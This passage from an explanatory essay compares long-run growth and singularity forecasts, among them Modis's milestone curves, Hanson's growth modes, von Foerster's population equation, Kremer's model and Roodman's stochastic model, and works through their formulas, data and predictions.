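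Their result for Panov's list depends heavily on his last entry. They require the curve to pass through the rate in 1950, which they calculate from the gap of about 40 years between 1950 and the end of the Communist bloc. The fitted β of 0.608 means that this gap is 60.8 percent of the time from 1950 to the singularity, so the singularity comes about 66 years later, in 2016. If Panov had ended his list with the first iPhone in 2007, the gap would have been 57 years and the singularity would have come in about 2044.

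The third list comes from a theory that divides human history into four systems of production: hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, trade and industry, and the current "scientific-cybernetic" system. Each has six phases, whose relative lengths stay about the same from one system to the next. Grinin and colleagues use this regularity to date future phases and expect the revolution that began around 1950 to last until the 2060s or 2070s. They find a hyperbola, as in Korotayev's fits to the other lists, but its singularity comes most of a century later.

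*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds that a deterministic hyperbola gives a date with no indication of its uncertainty. The error margins in the table allow for scatter around the curve, but not for a different choice of events. Panov's date of 2004 and Korotayev's of 2027 come from the same list but are 23 years apart, several times the 3-year margin.

### Explosion, slowdown or S-curve

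People who accept the curve disagree about what happens when it nears its limit. Kurzweil expects an explosion of technological progress, but he didn't compute his date of 2045 from the milestones. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he seems to have extrapolated the falling price of computation and guessed how much machine computation would transform society. The description of one of his later books still gives 2045 as the year when people will supposedly connect their brains to AI and become a million times more intelligent.

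In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) also denied that he meant a point of infinity. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer has difficulty seeing beyond. On that reading, the date at which a fitted curve becomes infinite does not directly affect his forecast. The milestones can at most support his general claim that change is accelerating.

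Nazaretyan expects a turning point around the middle of the century, from which history could take several paths. He thinks the outcome will depend on whether people learn to restrain themselves as their technology becomes more powerful. He attributes the date to three independent calculations, by Panov, Kurzweil and the Australian economist Graeme Snooks. Korotayev objects that Snooks did not calculate a singularity, that Kurzweil never formally extrapolated the curve, and that Panov calculated a date of 2004.

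Korotayev interprets the singularity as a sign of an inflection point, after which change slows, and he thinks the slowdown began a few decades before 2027. His evidence comes from outside the lists. Von Foerster's equation for world population, which reaches infinity at almost the same date, stopped fitting the data in the early 1970s, and Korotayev cites studies that found slower technological and economic growth in recent decades. Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, calculated in 2001 that the singularity had occurred in 1981, and he also described the years since 1981 as a slowdown.

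Hyperbolic growth must eventually stop, but the formula doesn't predict what will stop it or when. Bellina and colleagues point out that their model includes no limits on growth, such as scarce resources, so its singularity has practically nothing to do with when growth will slow. The lists don't show this either, because Panov's ends in 1991 and the version of Modis's that Korotayev used ends in 1995.

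Modis replaces the hyperbola with an S-curve. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all his milestones are equally important, so the complexity that each adds is one divided by the gap. This "complexity" is therefore Korotayev's rate under another name, and Modis never measures it separately. He expects it to rise and fall along a bell-shaped curve, so that total complexity follows an S-curve. His two fits give very different dates for the milestones after the Internet:

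| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential fit uses the milestone's number instead of the year, so it also reaches a finite limit, in about 2021. In an earlier chapter, Modis calculated that exponential change would require more milestones in 2025 than in the twentieth century. By his count, none of the five milestones that the exponential fit predicted had appeared, and he took this as support for the S-curve.

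That is a fair test of the exponential fit, whose definite predictions failed by Modis's own standard. It is weaker evidence for the S-curve, because Modis acknowledges that the two fits describe the data about equally well except for the most recent point, the 45-year gap between 1950 and 1995. If that gap had been shorter, he would have had little reason to prefer the S-curve.

Modis has since added AI as a new milestone, which he dates to 2023 and ranks with the Internet and the printing press. It came 10 years earlier than his S-curve had predicted and 14 years later than the exponential fit had. His revised S-curve, which covers only the human past, puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052 and the one after that between 2085 and 2092.

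On Modis's dates, the last four gaps are about 125, 50, 45 and 28 years, so the milestones have continued to speed up, though less regularly than a hyperbola requires. The revised S-curve predicts 27 to 29 years for the current gap and 35 to 40 for the next. The gaps would therefore not clearly lengthen until the second half of the century, and until then the S-curve will be hard to distinguish from continued acceleration unless another milestone arrives early. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a milestone. Modis had earlier dismissed everything since 1995, a period that included smartphones and social media, as "many small ones".

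## History as a sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson searched estimates of world product for growth modes, which are long periods of steady exponential growth. He found three (hunting, farming and industry) and then asked when a fourth might begin and how fast it would grow. With this method, a forecaster doesn't have to decide which historical events were important.

Hanson revised the model several times between 1998 and 2000. The figures below come from the May 2000 version unless another date is given.

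### Adding exponentials together

Hanson used De Long's series, changing only the period before 10,000 BCE, where he replaced Deevey's guesses with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. The series has 54 points. Its unit is the output of one person living at subsistence level, so for most of the past the series is close to a count of people.

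The doubling time of the hunting mode depends almost entirely on the early population figures. The population in the series rises from 10,000 in 2 million BCE to 4 million in 10,000 BCE. This 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings in 1.99 million years, or about 230,000 years per doubling. If the series dated the population of 10,000 to 200,000 BCE instead, the doubling time would be about 22,000 years.

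Hanson's first formula is a sum of exponentials. A slow-growing term starts out largest, and faster ones overtake it in turn. His best fit has four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its average error is 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola he found.

Hanson interprets three of the terms as hunting, farming and industry. The term with a 58-year doubling time, which is the largest term from 1730 to 1903, has no obvious meaning. He thinks it is there only because industry took over more gradually than a sum of three terms allows.

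### A formula for sharp and gradual transitions

To get rid of the unexplained term, Hanson combined the modes with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and the exponent a sets how sharp the transition is. If a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. If a is very large, C is the larger of the two, so growth switches instantly to the faster mode. As a approaches zero, the transition becomes infinitely slow.

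The exponent has this effect because it determines how much each mode counts towards overall growth. If x grows at the rate g_x and y at the rate g_y, then C grows at the rate

g = (x^a·g_x + y^a·g_y) / (x^a + y^a).

This is an average of the two rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. When a is small, the weights are similar even if x and y are very different, so the new mode affects growth long before it catches up with the old one.

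The best fit with three modes has an average error of 1.7 percent. Hanson adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison:

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Halvings of the doubling time | Doublings of world product | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | | about 16 | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 7.3 | 8.9 | |
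| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The doublings of world product measure actual output relative to what the earlier modes alone would have produced. By 2000, for example, industry had made world product about 590 times (2^9.2) as large as farming would have made it.

The exponents imply transitions of very different lengths. The new mode's weight takes ln(81) / [a·(g_y − g_x)] to rise from 10 to 90 percent. This gives about 2,400 years for farming, or less than three of its doubling times. For industry it gives about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234, or 68 doubling times. With an exponent of 1, the industrial transition would have taken only 40 years.

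Hanson interprets an exponent above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaced the old one, as farming did when it competed with hunting for land and labour. With an exponent below 1, the modes help each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology then improved farming.

He admits that the 2020 date doesn't fit this interpretation well. It implies that "farming" still contributed more than "industry" in 2000, so the old mode must include much of the economy outside agriculture. He suggests that the new mode may really be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double.

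### How fast the next mode would be

Hanson assumes that the next transition would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones did. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 152 from brains to hunting, 246 from hunting to farming, and 144 from farming to industry. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, by these factors gives a next doubling time of 15, 9, and 16 days, respectively.

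The close agreement depends on the CES formula. With the four-term sum, the same method gives doubling times of about three weeks, five weeks, one year and four years.

For illustration, Hanson supposes that a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks begins to affect growth noticeably in 2041. If the transition were as gradual as the industrial one and met no limits, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He acknowledges that this sounds fantastic, but argues that a correct forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand. He also notes that computer hardware had been doubling in capability every one to two years for decades.

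Hanson has stated the forecast with varying confidence. In June 1998, he wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) that the economy might move within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the abstract of April 2000, he called a new mode within a century "likely", with a doubling time of weeks. In the May abstract, he used "may" instead.

The October 2000 version kept both formulas and the same three modes. According to its abstract, each mode multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. But Hanson now wrote that this only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. In the main text, the May conclusion that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change became "could see" in the later wording quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic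 growth*.

Hanson returned to the subject in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. The published article says he expects a discontinuity more dramatic than those of farming and industry. He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that this was a bit too bold and that his last draft had said "may".

### The six-year doubling time

The article also forecasts that growth would speed up by between 60 and 250 times, so that an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in a week to a month, according to the passage quoted by Econlib (2008). But dividing 15 years by those factors gives a range of three weeks to three months. Getting a week to a month requires a starting doubling time of about six years, which industry eventually reaches in Hanson's model.

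World product has never sustained such a short doubling time. The programmer Hal Finney questioned the figure in March 2000 and thought 15 or 58 years was more reasonable. Hanson replied in an email, *Re* (2000), that the world was still midway through the transition, when growth is only half as fast as it will be at the end. A doubling time of 15 years over the previous half-century was therefore consistent with the model.

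Growth since then has been slower than the model predicts. With the parameters in the table, world product should have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, or 5.4 percent a year. Roodman reports that it doubled, which is 3.7 percent a year. Growth was supposed to be rising towards 12 percent a year, though two decades of slow growth don't refute a transition that is supposed to last four centuries.

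If industry's real doubling time is about 20 years, industry is only 45 times as fast as farming, and the two-week forecast gets longer. Dividing 20 years by 45 gives a little over five months, and dividing it by 246, the speed-up for farming, gives one month. Either would still be a very large acceleration, but the past speed-ups would no longer be nearly equal.

### When the next mode would begin

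To estimate a date, Hanson needs something that stays roughly constant from one mode to the next. He tries two possibilities with the CES formula. One is that each mode raises world product by a similar factor before the next one arrives. The other is that each mode's own component doubles a similar number of times while it is dominant. He also applies the first possibility to the four-term sum:

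| Constant across modes | Same as farming | Same as hunting | Same as brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in world product (CES) | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings while dominant (CES) | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |
| Gain in world product (four-term sum) | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |

The dates in the middle row are easy to check. Industry becomes dominant in 2020 and its component doubles every 6.3 years, so 7.6 doublings take 48 years, until about 2068, and 16 doublings take 101 years, until about 2121.

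Hanson prefers the CES formula, whose dates range from 1976 to 2120. Two of these had already passed when he published them. By 2000, industry had raised world product by a larger factor than either hunting or farming had, and no new mode had replaced it. So either the gain per mode is not constant, or it varies too much for two cases to give a useful date. The four-term sum gives another date, 1963, if industry is assumed to match the unexplained 58-year mode.

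### Forecasts from earlier data

Hanson tested his formulas by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with what happened next. World product grew by a factor of 37 between 1900 and 2000. The four-term sum forecast a factor of 35. The CES formula forecast only 22, mainly because it put the start of industry's dominance in 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concludes that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

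The four-term sum did well in this test, but Hanson prefers the formula with the worse forecast. The test also starts too late to show whether his method can predict a new mode, because industry was already affecting growth in 1900.

Hanson's table allows a rough version of that harder test. A forecaster in 1700 who knew about brain growth, hunting and farming, but not industry, could have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by the two earlier speed-up factors, 152 and 246, to predict a new doubling time of about six or four years. That is close to his figure for industry, though much shorter than the doubling times observed so far.

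The forecast date would have been badly wrong. If farming had lasted for 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, it would have remained dominant until about 3230. With 16 doublings, as for brains, it would have lasted until about 9700. The forecaster would have had no reason to expect industry within a century.

### Turning past modes into a probability

An analyst can also calculate the probability that the present mode ends within a given number of doublings. The simplest assumption is that a mode has the same chance of ending in each doubling, however long it has lasted. If modes end at a rate of λ per doubling, the chance that one lasts more than n doublings is e^(−λn).

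Hunting lasted for about 8.9 doublings and farming for about 7.5. Industry has lasted for about 10 so far, counting Hanson's 9.2 up to 2000 and roughly one since. The likelihood of these three facts is

λe^(−8.9λ) · λe^(−7.5λ) · e^(−10λ) = λ²·e^(−26.4λ).

The last factor has no λ in front because industry has not ended. The analyst also needs a prior, a weighting of the possible values of λ before seeing the data. A common choice when little is known is 1/λ, which gives every power of ten the same weight. Averaging over λ with this prior, the chance that industry ends within x more doublings is

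1 − [26.4 / (26.4 + x)]².

The chance that the mode ends within two more doublings is 1 − (26.4/28.4)², or about 14 percent. It reaches 50 percent after about 11 doublings (26.4·(√2 − 1)). If each doubling takes 20 years, these periods are 40 years and about 220 years.

The result depends heavily on how likely very long modes are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common. Suppose that the chance of a mode lasting for more than n doublings falls as (1 + n)^(−k), where k is unknown, and that the prior is 1/k. The same steps then give

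1 − [6.83 / (6.83 + ln((11 + x)/11))]²,

where 6.83 is the sum of the natural logarithms of 9.9, 8.5 and 11. The two assumptions compare as follows:

| Further doublings | Chance of ending by then, constant risk | Chance of ending by then, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 14% | 5% |
| 5 | 29% | 10% |
| 11 | 50% | 18% |
| 50 | 88% | 36% |
| 175 | 98% | 50% |

The heavy-tailed version is hard to believe at the long end. After 175 doublings, world product would be about 5 × 10^52 times its present size, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the Earth. Physical limits would stop growth long before that. This makes the constant-risk version more plausible, but it also reveals an ambiguity in both versions, which give the chance that the present mode ends but not whether faster growth or stagnation follows.

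Unlike Hanson's method, the constant-risk version does not treat industry as overdue. Hanson assumes that modes last for similar numbers of doublings, so his formula can give dates in the past. Under constant risk, the figures of 8.9 and 7.5 doublings are similar mostly by luck. Two random durations would be at least this close in ratio only about 9 percent of the time. Their closeness is slight evidence for Hanson's assumption, and it comes from a single pair.

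Including brain growth as a third completed mode of 16 doublings hardly changes the constant-risk result. The chance that the current mode ends within two doublings becomes 13 percent, and the median stays at 11 doublings. The calculation can therefore serve as a starting point, but other evidence could easily outweigh it. Raising the chance to 50 percent would require evidence that is about six times as likely if the mode ends within two doublings as if it doesn't.

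### Counting the modes

These calculations treat the number of modes as known, but Hanson's two fits give different numbers of modes. In the four-term sum, the doubling time halves 8.1 times between hunting and farming, then 3.9 times at the next transition and 1.9 times at the one after, so the number of halvings itself falls by about half each time. If that pattern continued, the next mode would have a doubling time of about eight years, and no later mode would ever have one shorter than about four. The four-term sum fits the data almost as well as the CES formula, which has the same number of adjustable parameters and a total squared error only 8.5 percent smaller.

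In a later Overcoming Bias post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson adds more modes, including the growth of genomes, which seem to have doubled about every half billion years. He now counts five changes of growth rate, and from these he again expects a transition within roughly a century, after which the economy would double every month or faster. The new mode would last only a year or so before something else changed.

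Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that nobody had clearly defined a change of growth mode, so others could count more than three. One reader pointed out that even three changes in the same direction are weak evidence. If speeding up and slowing down were equally likely, all three would be speed-ups one time in eight.

In a reply, a writer who appears to be Hanson argues that another speed-up is "more likely than not" unless there is substantial evidence against it, because the three most recent changes were all to much faster modes. Another reader had argued that growth must eventually fall close to zero. The response was that this is little evidence about the very next mode, especially if there are many modes in total.

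That is a reasonable defence of a modest claim about the direction of the next change, but it doesn't support a doubling time of two weeks or a date within a century. On the more specific forecast, Cold Takes similarly argues that there is no very strong reason to expect modes to follow any particular pattern, but that Hanson's figures are a reasonable best guess if they do.

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objects that Hanson doesn't specify what his model's errors should look like. A model needs to do this because any curve fits any data if the analyst can attribute the differences to error. Usually the errors should be independent of one another, but Hanson mentions that his largest ones come from swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Neighbouring errors are therefore related, and the 54 data points contain less information than 54 independent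 measurements would.

The small average error also partly reflects the number of parameters. Each of Hanson's formulas has eight, while a simple hyperbola has three. Another commenter adds that a model with more parameters spreads its initial probability over more possible versions, so a good fit by its best version counts for less. A fair comparison would have to correct for this.

### Brains as a growth mode

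Hanson's case for a regular pattern is much stronger if brain growth counts as a mode, because it adds another speed-up of about the same size. He derived the doubling time for brain size from two trends since the Cambrian explosion. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and the ratio of brain volume to the two-thirds power of body volume doubled about every 50 million years. The largest brain therefore grew by 1/50 + (2/3)/70 doublings per million years, or one doubling every 34 million years.

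This calculation assumes that the heaviest animals also had the largest brains for their size. More importantly, brain size is not a measure of output. Hanson says that the figures are not directly comparable, and includes brains because an economy like ours could not arise before there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. This is a plausible reason to think that brain growth came before economic growth, but it doesn't explain why the ratio between the doubling times for brain size and population should predict the ratio between two doubling times for output.

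A reader of Overcoming Bias asked what growth would mean for non-human primates, which have no economy. Without the brain mode, the forecast of the next doubling time uses only two ratios between past doubling times, one of which depends on how many people lived two million years ago. If the hunting doubling time were 22,000 years instead of 224,000, growth under farming would have been only 24 times as fast as under hunting. The same speedup from the current doubling time of 6.3 years would give a new doubling time of about three months.

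### Industry two million years ago

If world product is a sum of exponentials, every growth mode has been present since the beginning, because an exponential term is never zero. Roodman points out that in Hanson's model, the growth dynamics of all the major economic revolutions already existed in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and took different amounts of time to become noticeable.

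The four-term sum is absurd if taken literally, because the industrial term would have had to double about 133,000 times between 2 million BCE and 1903, starting at roughly one part in 10^40,000 of its 1903 size. With Hanson's parameters, it would not have reached the output of a single person at subsistence until the early fifteenth century.

A sum of exponentials can come from a real mechanism. A reader of Overcoming Bias showed that it is the general solution for a system whose parts each grow in proportion to the sizes of all the parts. The fast term then represents a combination of activities that reinforce one another, so it doesn't have to represent a literal tiny factory. But the rules connecting the parts must stay the same for two million years, for foragers and farmers as well as modern engineers.

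Hanson prefers a different explanation, that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In another version, a larger economy produces more attempts to discover a new mode, so the discovery tends to come at around a certain size. Either would explain why the economy didn't grow faster earlier, without requiring the new mode to exist before the transition.

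However, the minimum size for industry, let alone for whatever follows, can't be inferred from a minimum size for farming. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* raises a related objection to the forecast of speed, arguing that growth modes come from particular feedback loops, so the size of the next jump depends on the next loop and can't simply be copied from earlier jumps.

Roodman finds it plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, but he has seen no simple theory, written as equations for how the economy changes from one moment to the next, that produces this pattern. He also notes that repeated jumps would lead to a singularity even though growth within each mode is exponential.

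If every mode lasted eight doublings and had a doubling time 150 times shorter than the previous mode's, a mode with a doubling time of two weeks would last 16 weeks. The next would double about every two hours and last less than a day. All the remaining modes together would take only a few minutes more. Hanson expects physical limits to prevent this. Even a mode with a doubling time of two years that lasted 20 doublings would end after 40 years, and he thinks growth would probably reach those limits within a few decades at most.

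### Productivity that grows in a straight line

A growth mode is supposed to have a constant growth rate. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested this for productivity, which economists usually assume grows exponentially. In the additive alternative, productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage.

After the Second World War, US productivity rose each year by about 2.5 percent of its 1947 level. It had doubled after 40 years, which halved the growth rate to 1.25 percent even though the annual increase was the same. If the annual increase stays constant, the next doubling will take 80 years and the one after that 160.

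Jones and colleagues compared how well the exponential and additive models forecast productivity ten years ahead, using US data from 1890 to 2022. They first gave the exponential model 90 percent of the weight, then shifted weight towards whichever model forecast better. The data were inconclusive until about 1960, but by the end almost all the weight was on the additive model. Its typical error was 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model, on a scale where productivity in 1890 equals 1.

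The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries examined. Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan rose in nearly straight lines even during their economic "miracles". The evidence for China was ambiguous because growth there changed abruptly around 1980.

This result doesn't apply directly to world product, which also grows when there are more workers and more machines. As productivity rises, firms invest in more equipment, so output per hour rises by larger amounts each year even if productivity itself rises in a straight line. Jones and colleagues claim only that a straight line is a useful approximation, and they can't rule out that productivity curves upwards slightly.

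Still, the finding fits poorly with Hanson's model of industrial growth. In his model, growth speeds up towards a six-year doubling time, while under the additive model productivity growth slows in percentage terms until something raises the annual increase. The number of doublings would also be a poor measure of how long a mode lasts, since each doubling of productivity takes twice as long as the one before.

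The additive model still allows abrupt changes. In the United States, the annual increase in productivity roughly tripled between the 1920s and 1950. Over a longer period, growth in the most advanced economies seems to have been linear within each of three periods, from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930, and from 1930 until today. Several straight lines in a row, each steeper than the last, can look much like one exponential curve when plotted over a long period.

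If those are the real regimes, the period that Hanson treats as one slow transition to industry contains several breaks. These breaks are much closer together than the changes from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and the speed-ups are far smaller. Neither model that Jones and colleagues tested could have forecast the 1930s break from earlier data.

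## Continuous acceleration as a rival account

Hanson's growth modes and the straight lines that fit modern productivity both have breaks between them. A third group of writers thinks there were no breaks. In their account, growth depends on the current size of the human population or economy, and this relationship has stayed the same for thousands of years. They treat farming and industry as fluctuations along a single accelerating curve. A forecaster who accepts this doesn't need to count transitions, because the curve becomes infinite at a finite date.

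### Von Foerster's equation

The best-known early version comes from three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, start from the usual equation for a population N,

dN/dt = a·N,

where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and the population then levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. People form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is in effect playing a two-player game against nature, and a larger coalition may play it better. So they let a rise with population:

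a = a_0·N^(1/k).

Substituting this into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a_0·N^(1+1/k),

which is the general growth equation with B = 1/k. To solve it, consider the quantity N^(−1/k), which shrinks as the population grows. Its rate of change is

−(1/k)·N^(−1/k−1)·dN/dt = −a_0/k.

This is a constant, so N^(−1/k) falls in a straight line and reaches zero on some date t_0. On that date N is infinite. In full, the solution is

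N = K/(t_0 − t)^k,

where K = (k/a_0)^k.

They fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of k was 0.990, so B was about 1.01 and the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. K came to 179 billion and t_0 to 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. This value of t_0 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, which is von Foerster's birthday. The estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7 percent.

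By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Applied to the past, the formula gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago, which is not far from other guesses. But it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. They expected such inconsistencies because the formula assumes that people can communicate.

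### What the population did instead

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko 2025) gives the world population in 2023 as 8.06 billion. The formula's value for that year is around 50 billion. If the population grew by about 1 percent a year after 2023, it was roughly 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026.

Writers disagree about when the population left the curve, partly because its growth rate and its size did so at different times. The table compares the formula with the figures in Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*:

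| Decade | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual | Billions at end, formula | Billions at end, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Actual population growth was fastest in the 1960s and then slowed, while the formula required it to keep speeding up. But the population was already above the formula's curve, and it stayed there until the 1990s. The departure from the formula therefore appears around 1970 in growth rates but 25 years later in totals.

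The population left the curve because people had fewer children. Roodman cites UN figures that put the world average at 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation he adopts is that better technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Von Foerster and colleagues had warned that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death", and they wanted society to hold the average family to just above two children. The birth rate has since fallen most of the way to that level without a world authority setting the target.

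### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues gave only a loose reason why a larger population should grow faster. Kremer derived the same equation from two economic assumptions.

The first, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. Suppose land is fixed and output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is the population. The exponent α is less than 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Output per person is then A·p^(α−1). The population grows when this is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below, so income per person always returns to the same level. Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if α is two-thirds.

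The second assumption is that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so each new idea raises everyone's productivity. Technology then grows at the rate g·p, where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of population = [g/(1−α)]·p.

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. If each invention raises productivity by a fixed amount rather than a fixed percentage, the growth rate is proportional to p^α, or about p^(2/3), and the formula still becomes infinite at a finite date. So the recent finding that productivity rises in straight lines need not contradict Kremer. Productivity would rise in a straight line with a constant number of inventors and curve upwards with a growing number.

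In Kremer's data, which run from 1 million BCE to 1990, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.5 percentage points higher. He also tested for a break at the Industrial Revolution and found none in 1800 when he used all the data, but he could find one if he ended the data in 1960, before population growth levelled off.

Kremer did not expect an infinite population. In his fuller model, population can't grow fast enough to keep up with ever faster improvements in technology, so incomes slowly rise. Richer people eventually have fewer children, and population growth declines. This is broadly what happened, but Kremer was writing three decades after the growth rate peaked, so he already knew his model had to explain the decline.

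### Regions cut off by the sea

The world population series is a weak test of this theory because many of its early figures are guesses. Kremer found a second test that hardly uses them. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world, which then had almost no contact for more than 11,000 years. If these regions all started with similar technology and equally dense populations, the largest would have had the most inventors, so it should have progressed fastest and ended up the most densely populated.

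He assumed a starting density of 0.031 people per square kilometre everywhere and chose the value of g that gives the right density for the Old World in 1500. The model then predicts the others:

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² in 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

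Technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Old World was ahead, the Americas had farming, cities and calendars, and Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked several tools that mainland Australians had, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, at most about a fiftieth the size of Tasmania, the last inhabitants died about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If land area made no difference, the chance of this order would be one in 24 for the four inhabited regions and one in 120 for all five.

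The numbers fit less well than the order. The Americas were more than six times as crowded as predicted, and the value of g needed for the Old World is about six times the one Kremer got from world population. He suggests that the estimate for 10,000 BCE may be too low, that the land differed in quality, and that sub-Saharan Africa perhaps shouldn't count as part of the Old World. Large landmasses also have more climates and more domesticable species than small ones, so they might have pulled ahead even if the number of inventors had made no difference.

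Still, this is the best evidence for the feedback between people and ideas, because it doesn't depend on a reconstructed growth curve. But it doesn't show that the curve was smooth. The regions would have finished in the same order if larger populations reached the next growth mode sooner, as one of Hanson's explanations implies.

### Growth with random shocks

Kremer's statistical method treats the error in each period separately. In a process that feeds on itself, errors don't stay separate. A plague that kills a third of the people also removes a third of the inventors, so growth is slower for centuries afterwards. Roodman built this into a model that he wrote up in 2020 and posted as a preprint in 2026. Informally, his equation is

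growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shock,

where y is world product and δ is a small constant loss or gain, such as the loss of skills that nobody passes on. A new shock arrives at every moment and changes the size of the economy, which changes all later growth. The model therefore gives a range of possible histories instead of a single curve. In some of them, an epidemic or a change in climate delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

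Fitted to world product since 10,000 BCE, the model gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. An economy ten times as large then grows about 3.5 times as fast. Exponential growth would require B to be zero, which is 11 standard errors away. Starting from the world economy of 2019, half of the simulated futures become infinite by 2047, and the chance that one never does is about 1 in 10^69. Other versions of the data give other dates:

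| Data | B | Median infinite date |
|---|---|---|
| World product since 10,000 BCE | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's version, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World product since 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

The first two rows differ only in the last 19 years of data, and including those years makes the median singularity date 16 years later. The median date was 31 years away as of 2000 and still 28 years away as of 2019, so it has receded almost as fast as time has passed.

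It also implies testable growth rates. Without the shocks and δ, the annual growth rate on such a curve is 1/(B × years remaining until the singularity). With a singularity in 2047, world product should have been growing by 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but it had averaged 3.7 percent since 2000. It should be growing by almost 9 percent a year in 2026 and by 18 percent in 2037.

Roodman tested whether errors in the ancient figures could explain the result. He cut them all by amounts that reflect their uncertainty, up to a factor of 2.7 for the earliest, and then raised them all in the same way. The date moved only to 2050 and 2043. But because this check moves every early figure in the same direction, it does little to test what happens if one important figure, such as the population in 1 CE, is wrong and its neighbours are right.

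Most observations fall close to the middle of the range the model predicts, but the errors come in runs. World product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is progressively higher within the predicted range, and from 1960 onwards it is progressively lower. If history were a smooth process with independent shocks, the high and low values would be mixed. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 10 percent chance of world product being as high as it was in 1820, so the Industrial Revolution is mildly surprising on this view.

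The model performs worse on the distant past. When the data start in 1 million BCE, it gives a 98 percent chance that the economy never takes off, and the economy took off in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman suggests that we may be the lucky case, since otherwise nobody would be here to fit models, or that the model leaves out too much. He prefers the shorter series partly because language may have changed how people shared ideas, in which case a single equation shouldn't cover the periods before and after it. He thus allows for at least one exception to the claim that history had no breaks.

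### What the infinite date means

In a summary quoted by Vox, Roodman says only that some sort of economic explosion will come "if the patterns of history continue". He does not forecast infinite output in 2047. He treats the infinity as a sign that the model omits something that starts to matter as growth speeds up, and he names three possible omissions.

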